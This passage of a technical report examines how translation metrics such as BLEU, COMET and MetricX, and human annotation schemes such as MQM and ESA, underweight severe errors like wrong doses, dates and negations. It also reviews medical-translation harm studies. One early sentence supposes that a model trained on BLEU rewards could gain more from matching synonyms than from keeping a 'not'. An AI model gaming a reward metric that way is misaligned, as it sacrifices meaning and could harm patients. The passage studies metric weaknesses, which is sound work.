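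Commercial tools and new research also still use BLEU. It is the only metric that Google's AutoML Translation service supports for evaluating custom models, according to Google Cloud's *Evaluate translation models*, though customers can use learned metrics through a separate service. *EviSI* (2026) uses averaged sentence BLEU as a baseline for judging simultaneous interpreting, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) presents software that calculates BLEU for each sentence while a model is training. If developers rewarded a model for raising that score, matching the reference's choice of synonym could increase the reward more than keeping a "not".

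People who study negation generally use other methods. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) replaced BLEU with pairs of German translations that differ only in polarity, for example because one lacks the word "nicht". Nguyen and colleagues had a language model classify each translation as affirmative or negative. They used chrF and COMET only to measure general quality, because earlier work had found that both learned and n-gram-based metrics often misjudge polarity.

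## What COMET and other learned metrics miss

Learned metrics such as COMET handle negation far better than BLEU. When a translation reverses the meaning of a sentence, they nearly always score it below a correct one. They are weaker on numbers and dates. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026) found that one COMET model took off an average of 10.5 points out of 100 for a changed negation but only 1.5 for a wrong number.

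### How COMET produces a score

COMET starts from XLM-R, a neural network that has learned from text in about a hundred languages and represents them all in the same way, so that software can compare a translation directly with its source. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, describe how COMET gets from three texts to one number:

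1. XLM-R encodes the source, the translation and the reference, turning each word or part of a word into a vector (a long list of numbers).
2. COMET pools the vectors of each text into one vector for the whole text, for example by averaging them.
3. It combines the three pooled vectors into one.
4. A final layer, the regression layer, turns this vector into a score.

The network learns to predict human ratings collected in past WMT tests. Most of these are direct assessments, in which annotators score each segment from 0 to 100 (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*). COMETKiwi, the version for quality estimation, does not use the reference. COMET and COMETKiwi both produce scores between 0 and 1, which this section multiplies by 100.

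COMET can learn to penalise a wrong dose only if the training data contain such errors and the raters marked them down, because this procedure includes no explicit definition of a dose.

Two newer metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, also learn from human ratings. xCOMET marks individual errors in the translation as well as scoring it. MetricX starts from a different multilingual network, mT5, and predicts MQM scores, so a lower number is better. Its developers also trained it on many synthetic examples of translations that leave out or add content, as Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*

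### Right order, small penalty

Kalogeros and colleagues had two translation experts add one error to each of a set of correct Greek translations of English sentences, producing 1,850 pairs of correct and faulty translations. COMETKiwi scored the correct version higher in 94.5 per cent of the pairs. The study also tested five general-purpose embedding models, which turn each sentence into a single vector and measure how similar two vectors are.

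| Error | COMETKiwi passes (%) | COMETKiwi's average penalty (points out of 100) | Embedding models pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 99.3 | 12.0 | 81–93 |
| Named entity | 98.7 | 11.3 | 93–99 |
| Negation | 99.3 | 10.5 | 90–95 |
| Unit or currency | 90.0 | 6.2 | 76–86 |
| Number | 89.3 | 1.5 | 97–99 |
| Tense or aspect | 82.7 | 1.1 | 47–71 |
| Date or time | 72.0 | 0.3 | 93–100 |

The pass rate for numbers looks fairly good, but an aggregate score depends on the size of the penalty. If one sentence in 1,000 has a wrong number, a penalty of 1.5 points lowers the mean by 0.0015. If every sentence had a wrong number, the mean would fall by about 1.5 points. If every sentence had a wrong date, it would fall by 0.3 points. The pass rate for dates is 72 per cent, which isn't far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

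These figures come from one metric and one language pair, and only 75 pairs had date errors and 50 had unit errors. COMETKiwi also has no reference translation to compare the numbers with. But earlier work found a similar weakness in versions of COMET that do use one.

### The first evidence, from 2022

Amrhein and Sennrich looked for COMET's weaknesses by letting it choose translations. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a translation system generates many candidate translations of a sentence and a metric scores each candidate as if the others were references. If x is the source, S the set of candidates and u the metric, the score of candidate h is

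(1 / |S|) × Σ u(x, h, h′), summed over every h′ in S

This method selects the candidate that the metric scores highest, so it tends to expose errors that the metric barely penalises.

Amrhein and Sennrich generated 100 candidate translations for each of about 2,000 sentences, half from German into English and half the other way. In one sentence, a musician called Green left his band in 1970, but COMET selected a translation in which he left in 1980. The researchers then checked every apparent number error in the selected translations by hand. When BLEU was used to select translations, 4.4 per cent of the numbers were wrong, compared with 7.2 per cent for a COMET model trained on direct assessments and 16.6 per cent for one trained on MQM scores, even though MQM annotators mark errors one by one.

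In a second experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich measured the size of the penalty by making small changes to human translations, such as altering a digit or replacing a name, and recalculating the scores. On COMET's scale at the time, the score fell by an average of 0.037 for changes to numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for ordinary nouns. Switching to a second, equally good human translation of the same sentence moved the score up or down by an average of 0.111, about three times the average loss for a wrong number.

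Random candidates are worse than the translations COMET normally scores, so the test may have exaggerated the problem. When Amrhein and Sennrich used two human translations as the references instead, the penalties grew, but they were still smallest for numbers and largest for nouns. An earlier WMT test had found that COMET usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. The two results are compatible because COMET usually ranks the correct translation higher when the number is the only difference, but a translation with the wrong number can still rank higher if COMET scores the rest of its wording slightly better.

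To make COMET more sensitive to such errors, Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names to the 640,000 original training examples and lowered the ratings of the added translations by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations. With the largest reduction, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of number and name errors than to changed nouns, but it still reacted too weakly when one digit replaced another. Adding more synthetic data didn't help further. The retrained models agreed with human rankings of systems about as well as the original did, with average correlations within 0.006, so a developer who looked only at that agreement would have seen no reason to prefer them.

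Later that year, *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation* (Alves, Rei and colleagues, 2022) tested whether newer metrics did better. Its method, SMAUG, uses language models and simple rules to introduce one critical error into a correct translation: a wrong name, a wrong number, an added or removed negation, invented content or missing content. The resulting test set has 632 hand-checked items in Spanish, Portuguese and English.

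The test was deliberately hard for metrics that use a reference. The good translation came from a translation system and used different words from the reference, while the bad one was the reference itself with an error added. A metric that mostly measures similarity to the reference would score the bad one higher.

BLEU and chrF did so most of the time. The 2020 version of COMET usually chose correctly for negation, added content and missing content, but did poorly on names and numbers. The metrics submitted to WMT in 2022, including a new version of COMET and an early version of MetricX, did much better on all five types of error. Metrics that don't use a reference translation did best, presumably because they had to compare the translation with the source. Names and numbers were still the hardest for both groups.

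### Where a one-word error can get lost

Researchers have measured the weak penalties but can mostly only guess at their causes. One possible cause is pooling. If COMET averages the 25 word vectors in a sentence, a change to one vector moves the average by only a twenty-fifth as much. The real effect is harder to predict, because changing one word also changes the vectors of the words around it.

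The Greek study gives some reason to doubt that pooling is the main problem. The five embedding models also reduce each sentence to a single vector, yet they registered 97 to 99 per cent of the number errors, against 89 per cent for COMETKiwi, so a pooled vector can evidently retain a number. This isn't a direct test of COMET because the models differ in many other ways, but it suggests that some of the loss happens later, when the metric learns which differences matter to human raters.

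Critical errors may also be too rare in the training data. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by retraining, and the partial improvement suggests that rarity is only part of the cause. They lowered ratings by at most 0.8 standard deviations, so larger reductions might have worked better. They suspect that XLM-R itself gives different numbers, and perhaps different rare names, very similar vectors that later training can't easily separate, but they didn't test this.

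The training objective could add to the problem. Regression models usually minimise the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. Suppose that one training example in 1,000 has a wrong number, and that raters took 50 points off for it. A metric that ignored the number would add

0.001 × 50² = 2.5

to its mean squared error. Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET's scores for English into German differed from human ratings by an average of 10.4 points, which implies a mean squared error of at least 108. Learning to check numbers would therefore reduce the total by about 2 per cent at most, and a developer could gain more from a slightly better prediction of how much raters like ordinary sentences. If the raters had taken off only 10 points, the reduction would be less than 0.1 per cent.

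This calculation shows that the incentive is weak, but none of these studies measured how much it contributes. Squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight, so the training objective would reward checking numbers much more strongly if wrong numbers were common in the data and raters penalized them severely.

### What happens when the reference is wrong

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), the most detailed recent test of learned metrics, changes the reference instead of the translation. It took 705 English segments with human-corrected translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged these references in seven ways. It then scored the same machine translation against both the clean and the damaged reference. The violation rate is the share of segments in which the translation scored higher with the damaged reference.

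The test covered eight metrics. Three of them, including COMETKiwi, don't use a reference, so their scores couldn't change. The table shows the violation rates for the other five, averaged over the three language pairs. UniTE is a learned metric that can work with or without a reference.

| Change to the reference | chrF (%) | BERTScore (%) | UniTE (%) | xCOMET-XXL (%) | MetricX-24-XXL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
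| Typing errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fragments left in English | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole text in a third language | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Neighbouring segment used instead | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Negation added or removed | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Names replaced | 98 | 95 | 65 | 27 | 23 |

The learned metrics responded correctly to at least 93 per cent of the reversed negations. They failed far more often on replaced names, especially when few names were replaced. In the segments with the fewest replacements, which Kim and colleagues describe as a single mismatched name, the violation rate was 38 per cent for xCOMET-XXL and 30 per cent for MetricX-24-XXL. In the segments with the most, it fell to 9 and 12 per cent. Real references usually resemble the harder case, since 87 per cent of the reference segments in which WMT annotators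 had marked a wrong name contained only one wrong name.

The replaced names in the references also changed how nine translation systems ranked. They reversed the order of two or three of the 36 possible pairs under xCOMET-XXL, one to three under MetricX-24-XXL and six to eight under chrF.

These results don't show that xCOMET would miss 38 per cent of the wrong names in translations. When only the reference is wrong, the translation still matches the source, so the score from a metric that relied on the source should barely change. Small random changes in either direction would then produce a violation rate near 50 per cent. When a system mistranslates a name, the translation matches neither the source nor the reference. In the Greek study, where the error was in the translation, COMETKiwi passed the test on 98.7 per cent of the changed names, though Alves and colleagues had found names difficult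 for metrics that use a reference.

The replaced names also raised chrF scores by an average of 43 points out of 100, which is odd because changing only the name should usually have made the reference match the translation slightly less well. In one published example, the English sentence is about how long a device runs on a full charge and contains no name, but the altered German reference contains the surname Weber and rewords most of the sentence. If many of the altered references were reworded like this, some of the violations may reflect a closer match in wording and have little to do with names. Kim and colleagues, however, interpret the higher scores as evidence that the metrics give the error a higher score.

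The experiment is still useful because real references contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that WMT annotators marked at least one error in 19 to 87 per cent of reference segments, depending on the year and language pair. If a reference has the wrong dose, a metric that relies on it will score the correct translation lower than one that repeats the mistake.

A smaller test used naturally occurring errors. WMT's 2024 English-to-German data had two human translations of each segment. Kim and colleagues took 288 segments in which annotators found no error in the second translation, and scored it against the first. chrF's correlation with human scores was 0.14 in the 73 segments where the first translation was also free of errors, and −0.16 in the 215 where it was flawed. MetricX's correlation barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.24. xCOMET's fell from 0.32 to 0.25, but COMETKiwi's also fell,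 from 0.34 to 0.27, which suggests that those segments were simply harder to judge.

### Wrong titles and tenses in Classical Chinese

Quinjica and colleagues inserted errors into English translations of Classical Chinese texts, which few readers can check against the source. They made 1,031 altered versions of GPT-4o-mini's translations, each with one error. The errors came from a list that specialists compiled after reading real machine translations, such as "king" for "duke", "I" for "he", a missing subject or a present tense turned into the past.

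None of the metrics reliably penalised wrong titles or tenses. MetricX-24 did best overall. For example, it responded strongly to wrong pronouns, while COMET showed no clear response. Quinjica and colleagues suggest that MetricX's synthetic training data helped, which would fit the partial success of retraining COMET. However, they didn't compare versions of MetricX with and without these data. MetricX still failed badly on one of the most obvious errors, output in modern Chinese instead of English.

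The results are more useful for comparing errors than for counting how many each metric misses. Quinjica and colleagues standardised the changes in each metric's scores, which normally involves subtracting the metric's average change. A negative result could therefore mean that the metric penalised an error less than average, not that it scored the faulty version higher. The weak response to tense errors does match the Greek study, where COMETKiwi deducted only 1.1 points for them.

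### Longer inputs dilute the error

Many current tests score whole paragraphs, so a learned metric may have to condense several sentences into one score before scores are averaged over the test set. In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) examined how longer inputs affect metrics. They damaged French, Spanish and German machine translations of English documents that averaged 11 sentences. Each metric scored overlapping windows of one, three, six or nine sentences, and the document's score was the mean over all windows.

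Dahan and colleagues removed, repeated or reordered about a fifth of the sentences, and some of this damage was easy to see within a sentence pair. With one-sentence windows, nearly all the metrics scored the original above the damaged version in 90 to 100 per cent of documents. This accuracy fell as the windows grew, because more correct text surrounded each error. For a metric that prompts a language model, accuracy on removed sentences dropped from about 90 per cent with one-sentence windows to 75 per cent with nine-sentence windows.

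Other changes were visible only across sentences, such as inconsistent tenses or a repeated term replaced by a synonym. Scoring more sentences at a time helped some metrics, but not by much. COMETKiwi scored the original higher in only 32 per cent of the documents with inconsistent tenses when it was given one sentence at a time, and in 52 per cent when it was given nine. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and COMET's accuracy on tense stayed near that however many sentences it was given.

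Longer windows also made COMET more likely to lower the score for a change that shouldn't affect quality. When Dahan and colleagues split long sentences at a comma, the score fell in 76 per cent of documents with one-sentence windows and 89 per cent with nine-sentence windows.

They recommend windows of about three sentences as a compromise. They also note that some of the dilution comes from their own method, which weights every sentence in a window equally. The test didn't include reversed negations or wrong doses, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect of those errors on the score would disappear. But if a metric takes off only 1.5 points for a wrong number in a single sentence, it seems unlikely to take off more when eight correct sentences surround it.

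### Empty outputs and the wrong language

Learned metrics can also give high scores to useless outputs. BLEU gives an empty translation 0, but Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET gave empty English-to-German translations an average of 33.5, compared with 83.7 for a real system. COMETKiwi gave empty German-to-English translations 53.7, and in 8 of 550 cases it scored the empty line above the real translation. COMET learns mainly from valid machine translations, so its training data probably includes no empty ones rated 0.

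Output in the wrong language can lower the score even less. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced Ukrainian translations with Russian ones, COMET's mean score fell only from 83.2 to 80.7, while random but fluent Ukrainian sentences scored 47.2. A Ukrainian reader who doesn't know Russian would find both useless. COMETKiwi receives no information about which language the user asked for, which helps explain why quality-estimation metrics selected Russian documents for Kazakh speakers in the study by Kanojia and colleagues.

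COMET's scores also depend on the ratings in its training data. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained it without the lowest-rated quarter of the English–Chinese examples, the test translations averaged 78.9. When they removed the highest-rated quarter instead, the same translations averaged 75.1. They also trained COMET with the year of each WMT test placed before the translations. Because ratings had risen over the years, COMET learned to score later years higher. Changing only the label on a test set from 2019 to 2021 raised its mean score from 73.7 to 74.9, nearly as much as COMETKiwi's score fell for a wrong number in the Greek study.

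Zouhar and colleagues recommend checking for empty outputs and identifying the language of each translation, then giving any translation that fails a score of 0 before averaging. This works because simple software can recognise both problems, but finding a wrong dose in a fluent sentence requires comparing it with the source.

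## How human ratings lose severe errors

COMET learns from human ratings, so it is unlikely to learn about errors that the ratings don't reflect. Annotators overlook many severe errors, and when they do notice one, the scoring scheme limits how many points they can deduct. Averaging over annotators and segments reduces the effect of that deduction further.

The earlier formula for the effect of severe errors on the mean, p × d, assumed that annotators notice all of them. If they notice only a share q, the effect shrinks to

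p × q × d

System B's five reversed instructions in 1,000 sentences lowered its mean by 0.43 points. If annotators had noticed only a quarter of such errors, the mean would have fallen by only 0.11 points.

### Three scoring schemes

In direct assessment, annotators rate a translation from 0 to 100 and don't have to say what is wrong with it. WMT made this its official method in 2017, and COMET learns mostly from these ratings. The labels on the scale now describe how much of the meaning the translation keeps: none at 0, some at 33, most at 66 and all at 100. A sentence with one wrong digit keeps most of its meaning, so an annotator who took the labels literally could give it 66 or more.

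WMT's version of MQM comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). The researchers had professional translators mark every error in the output of leading systems, then added up penalties.

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Non-translation (the whole segment is too garbled to mark) | 25 |

Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, so 25 is also the worst possible total. A segment's score is the average of its annotators' totals, and a system's score is the average of its segment scores.

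*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESA as a cheaper alternative. Annotators mark errors but don't have to name their types, and then they rate the segment. Only the rating counts towards the system's score. The marking is meant to make annotators look for errors before they choose a number. WMT still uses ESA, and Kanojia and colleagues report the results of WMT's 2026 human evaluation in ESA points.

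### A wrong dose and five clumsy phrases

Suppose a system translates a five-sentence leaflet perfectly, except that it turns 1.5 milligrams into 15. A second system gets the dose right but writes one clumsy phrase in each sentence. One annotator notices all of these flaws and scores both translations.

| Scheme | Wrong dose | Five clumsy phrases |
|---|---|---|
| MQM penalty (lower is better) | (5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1 |
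| ESA score (higher is better) | (20 + 4 × 100) / 5 = 84 | (5 × 80) / 5 = 80 |
| Direct assessment (higher is better) | (66 + 4 × 100) / 5 = 93 | (5 × 80) / 5 = 80 |

MQM rates the two leaflets equally. ESA and direct assessment rate the dangerous one higher, but those results depend on assumed sentence scores. The 20 and the 80 come from the tutorial that Kocmi and colleagues gave their annotators. In its example, a dog ran outside, and the tutorial recommends 20 for a translation that says it "stayed inside" and 80 for one that says it "walked". The 66 comes from reading the scale literally. If each clumsy sentence scored 90 instead of 80, the clumsy leaflet would score higher than the dangerous one under ESA but still lower under direct assessment. With clumsy sentences at 80, even a score of 0 for the wrong dose would only produce a tie.

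The MQM result follows from the weights. The original MQM standard has a critical grade, with suggested penalties of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. With those weights, the wrong dose would add an average of 20 penalty points per sentence, and the clumsy phrases would add 1. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical grade because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text, and they expected annotators of general text to disagree about it. They tried penalties from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5, which gave the best balance between keeping the ranking of systems stable and telling the systems apart. This is a sensible way to rank news translation systems, but the resulting weight isn't an estimate of harm.

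The number has some independent support. Kocmi and colleagues compared the errors that ESA annotators marked with the overall scores those annotators gave, and found that a major error affected the score about 4.8 times as much as a minor one. But this is an average over all major errors, most of which are presumably much less dangerous than a tenfold overdose.

MQM also deducts 25 points for a garbled sentence but 5 for a fluent one that gives the wrong dose, although a patient is far more likely to notice the garbled sentence. Freitag and colleagues count a punctuation error as major if it changes the meaning, but an annotator who mistook a lost decimal point for a formatting slip would deduct only 0.1 points.

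Adding more severity grades doesn't solve the problem if the weights stay close together. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) proposed RATE, which grades errors from 1 to 5 and adds up the grades. One critical error, at grade 5, therefore adds as much to the total as five errors so slight that native speakers might overlook them.

### Errors that annotators overlook

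In their test of ESA, Kocmi and colleagues checked whether annotators were paying attention by replacing part of some translations with random words. One altered sentence read "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA annotators marked the damage in 56 per cent of cases and MQM annotators in 76 per cent. ESA annotators can also lower the overall score without marking anything, and they scored the damaged version below the original in 86 per cent of cases. Random words are much easier to spot than a wrong number in a fluent sentence, so annotators probably miss wrong numbers more often.

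The annotators seem to matter at least as much as the annotation scheme. Popov and colleagues took eight Russian translations of English texts from WMT24, seven by machines and one by a person, and had two further groups annotate them. The in-house evaluators were native Russian speakers with advanced English but not necessarily translation training, and the experts were professional translators.

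| Annotators | Scheme | Median time per translated segment | Major errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 1.68 |
| Expert translators | RATE | 6.3 minutes | 1.74 |

The in-house evaluators used almost the same procedure as WMT's annotators, with some extra examples in the guidelines, but marked more than seven times as many major errors. Part of the difference may come from a stricter definition of "major", but that can't explain why they also marked five times as many errors in total. They gave the translations from one leading system, Dubformer, a mean score of 76.0, compared with 90.5 from WMT's annotators.

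Experienced annotators can differ just as much. Kocmi and colleagues hired professionals who already knew MQM to repeat an earlier WMT annotation of German translations. The new group marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 in the original annotation.

Even careful annotators miss errors the first time. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, asked professional translators to review annotations without telling them whose they were. When reviewing their own annotations, the translators deleted about a tenth of the errors they had marked but marked 30 per cent more for Chinese into English and 41 per cent more for English into German.

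### How many severe errors they find

None of these counts show how many of the severe errors in a text an annotator finds, because that requires a list of the errors to compare with. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, made such lists for 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25. Three experts annotated each translation independently, typically spending 14 minutes on it. The researchers used two experts' annotations as the standard and tested the third expert, other annotators and automatic systems against each of them. They measured recall:

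recall = severe errors in the standard that the evaluator also marked / all severe errors in the standard

An error is severe if the expert who set the standard graded it 4 or 5 out of 5. The evaluator gets credit for finding the error if any of the evaluator's marks overlaps it by at least one character, whatever the mark's severity, but each mark can match only one error. Precision, the other measure in the table, is the share of the evaluator's own severe marks that match a severe error in the standard.

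| Evaluator | Recall of severe errors (%) | Precision of severe marks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 26.6 | 62.8 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 33.5 | 36.8 |
| In-house evaluators, comparing two translations | 55.7 | 63.2 |
| Third expert | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with two worked examples | 74.7 | 63.5 |
| Three language models combined | 82.0 | 70.6 |

In the combined system, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each annotate the translation, and Claude merges their reports. Adding two more models raised recall to 84.3 per cent but lowered precision to 66.2 per cent, so the three-model system did better overall.

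The WMT annotators marked 26.6 per cent of the errors, but they may have seen some of the others and found those passages acceptable. Experts also disagree about severity. When Popov and colleagues counted only marks that the evaluator had graded 3 or higher, the third expert's recall fell from 65.3 to 54.0 per cent. So for every 100 errors that one expert called severe, another gave about 54 at least a middling grade, marked 11 as slight and left 35 unmarked. GPT-5.4's recall fell by a similar amount, from 74.7 to 61.3 per cent.

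Other features of the test could push the figures up or down. The test used difficult segments on which translation systems disagreed, and severe errors may be easier to find in ordinary text. But a mark can overlap a severe error by chance or refer to a different problem in the same words, and an error that no expert noticed isn't counted.

High recall is also easier to reach by marking more text. In the same study's English-to-Chinese test, the three models found 59.8 per cent of the major errors in the standard, while a second human annotator found 17.8 per cent. But only 9.2 per cent of all the models' marks matched anything in the standard, compared with 18.1 per cent of the human's. This test's standard came from ESA annotators, who mark few errors, so some of the unmatched marks were probably real errors.

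### When one rater in three sees the error

If only one of three annotators notices the wrong dose, the sentence's MQM penalty is (5 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 1.7 points, which is less than the penalty for two clumsy phrases that all three marked. If their ESA scores are 20, 100 and 100, the sentence averages 73 and the five-sentence leaflet averages 94.7. The ESA tutorial recommends about 70 for a translation that is accurate but unnatural, so a score of 73 makes the overdose look like a style problem.

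Averaging makes sense when annotators differ in taste, because the mean fairly summarizes their opinions. But if only one of three annotators notices that the translation has 15 where the source has 1.5, the other two have missed an error, and their ratings don't deserve equal weight.

Hiring more annotators doesn't increase the average penalty. If each annotator notices a share q of severe errors, the expected penalty is q × d whether there are three annotators or thirty. But the chance that at least one of k annotators notices an error does rise, and if they notice errors independently, it is

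1 − (1 − q)^k

If the recall figures above approximate q, three WMT annotators would together catch 60 per cent of severe errors, and three experts would catch 96 per cent. The real figures are probably lower, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for others too. Still, the annotations already contain much of the information that averaging removes, and an evaluator could keep it by listing every severe error that anyone marked.

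Such a list would include false alarms. The translators in the study by Riley and colleagues deleted 21 to 25 per cent of another person's marks when they reviewed them, so someone would need to check each entry against the source. This would be much less work than annotating everything again.

### Agreement on major and rare errors

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how often annotators mark the same errors, using two WMT datasets and a collection of web pages in 70 language pairs. It reports agreement as F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. In the figures below, two annotators' marks match only if they overlap and have the same severity. The model in these figures is Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally the best of the four tested.

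| Data | Two people, major errors | Two people, minor errors | Model and person, major errors | Model and person, minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT23 (MQM) | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| WMT25 (ESA) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Web pages, 70 pairs (MQM) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

In both WMT datasets, people agreed more about major errors than minor ones, but the reverse was true for the web pages. Agreement was low in all cases.

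Agreement on rare kinds of error was often close to zero. In the WMT23 data, two annotators had an F1 of 0.04 for wrongly formatted currencies and 0.01 for inconsistent terminology, and all four models scored 0 on both. Annotators agreed more on the web pages, with an F1 of 0.25 for date errors and 0.23 for currency errors, where no model exceeded 0.13. These figures require both annotators to choose the same category, so they understate how often both saw a problem. A wrong dose would normally count as a mistranslation, a common category on which two annotators reached 0.37 in the WMT23 data. The low figures matter more when counting a particular rare error, because the count would depend heavily on who annotated the text.

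People caught one severe error far more reliably than models did. About 60 per cent of the translations into Egyptian Arabic in the WMT25 data were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators consistently gave these translations 0, but the language models gave them high scores because the meaning was right, even though the instructions required a 0 for the wrong variety. Almaghout and colleagues used older or smaller models than the three in the combined system above, and gave them no worked examples, so newer models may do better.

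### Whether expert annotation is good enough

Many researchers would reply that detailed expert annotation is still the best standard available. Riley and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard and MQM the state of the art. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) describes expert MQM annotation as the established standard for testing WMT's metrics.

Good evidence supports this view. When Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-annotate WMT's 2020 translations using MQM, every human translation ranked above every machine translation. WMT's own raters, some of them crowd workers, had placed one human translation from Chinese ninth of nine and a paraphrased human translation into German tenth of ten. The high recall of language models also supports this view in a way, since the only evidence for that recall is agreement with experts.

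Another advantage of detailed annotation over a single rating is that it keeps a list of the errors. Freitag and colleagues point out that others can calculate different scores from the same list, depending on which errors matter to them. A hospital could pick out the wrong doses and lost negations from the major errors and give them a penalty of 100 or simply count them. It would have to do this sorting itself, because WMT's version of MQM has no critical grade, but the capped penalties and the averaging would no longer matter.

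Reweighting can't recover errors that nobody marked, and one expert left unmarked about a third of the severe errors that another expert had marked. A second reader helps. Riley and colleagues found that two groups of translators agreed more closely after each had reviewed a first set of annotations, whether their own or a colleague's. Starting from a language model's annotations also improved agreement and took no extra time. But some reviewers trusted existing marks too much. When the researchers planted false major errors, reviewers left 13 per cent of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25 per cent in English-to-German translations. One reviewer left 79 per cent unchanged.

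Cost is one reason to use a model as the second reader. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov and colleagues estimate that one expert pass over 10,000 translations costs about $48,900, compared with $1,700 for three combined models. They also showed the models' reports to experts who had already annotated 600 translations. The experts then marked 7.0 errors per translation, up from 5.6, but the number they marked as severe rose only from 1.00 to 1.11. The study didn't check whether the added marks were correct.

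## What reviews of harm find in medical translations and speech transcripts

Under MQM and ESA, annotators rate how severe an error is as a translation error. Hospitals can instead ask reviewers how the error might affect a patient. Several studies have graded the same translations of discharge instructions, the written advice patients take home from hospital, for both quality and possible harm.

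### Accuracy and harm, sentence by sentence

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, ran 100 sets of emergency department instructions (647 sentences) through Google Translate. Bilingual translators turned the output back into English, and clinicians judged whether each sentence was accurate and, if not, whether it could cause significant harm.

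One doctor told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine", meaning to stop taking it, until they could talk to their kidney specialist. In the Spanish translation, the instruction was to keep the medicine, and in the Chinese translation, it was to keep taking it. The clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening.

| Sentence content | Spanish, inaccurate (%) | Spanish, potentially harmful (%) | Chinese, inaccurate (%) | Chinese, potentially harmful (%) |
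|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or results | 7 | 2 | 18 | 5 |
| Follow-up | 9 | 5 | 22 | 12 |
| Medication | 9 | 6 | 26 | 16 |
| When to come back | 13 | 2 | 23 | 9 |
| All sentences | 8 | 2 | 19 | 8 |

Google Translate's Spanish translations were more accurate for sentences about medication than for those about when to return to hospital, but the medication sentences were about three times as likely to be harmful. That ratio is uncertain because it is based on only five harmful sentences about medication and two about returning. Still, accuracy for medication was close to the Spanish average, so accuracy alone would not have shown anything unusual about those sentences.

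Khoong and colleagues reported rates per sentence, and sets averaged about 6.5 sentences. If harmful errors occurred independently, about 14 per cent of Spanish sets and 41 per cent of Chinese sets would contain at least one.

### From 148 sections to 34 instructions

Martos and colleagues counted harmful errors both ways. They took 34 instructions that doctors at Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families, with a median length of 243 words. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The hospital's informatics leaders preferred Azure, a dedicated translation system, to a large language model because they worried that a language model would invent text.

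The researchers cut the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Two other translators for each language scored the sections without knowing who or what had translated them, and the same person scored both versions of each instruction. They rated each section from 1 to 5 on fluency, adequacy (whether it was accurate, complete and appropriate), meaning and the severity of its errors. When they were unsure how an error would affect care, pediatricians decided.

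| Severity score | Effect on the patient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm | Check that the "test tube" is in the right place before each feeding (source: nasogastric tube) |
| 2 | Worse care | Expect "changes in poetry" after surgery (source: sensation) |
| 3 | Delayed care | An unintelligible word replaces "limping" in a list of reasons to call the cardiologist |
| 4 | Unclear | "Excessive sleeping" (source: lethargy) |
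| 5 | None | The words "on-call" are missing before a doctor's phone number |

Martos and colleagues called an error clinically impactful if it scored 3 or lower. That category is broader than this report's definition of a critical error because it includes delays and some mistakes that a reader would notice, such as the changes in poetry.

The last column of the table below gives the share of instructions that would contain an impactful error if such errors occurred independently and every instruction had the average of 4.35 sections.

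| Translation | Mean adequacy | Mean severity score | Sections with an impactful error (%) | Instructions with one (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, AI | 4.61 | 4.66 | 7 | 23.5 | 26 |
| Spanish, professional | 4.70 | 4.69 | 7 | 11.8 | 26 |
| Chinese, AI | 4.23 | 3.45 | 52 | 88.2 | 96 |
| Chinese, professional | 4.72 | 4.35 | 20 | 58.8 | 61 |
| Vietnamese, AI | 3.82 | 3.59 | 41 | 82.4 | 90 |
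| Vietnamese, professional | 4.36 | 4.42 | 14 | 38.2 | 47 |
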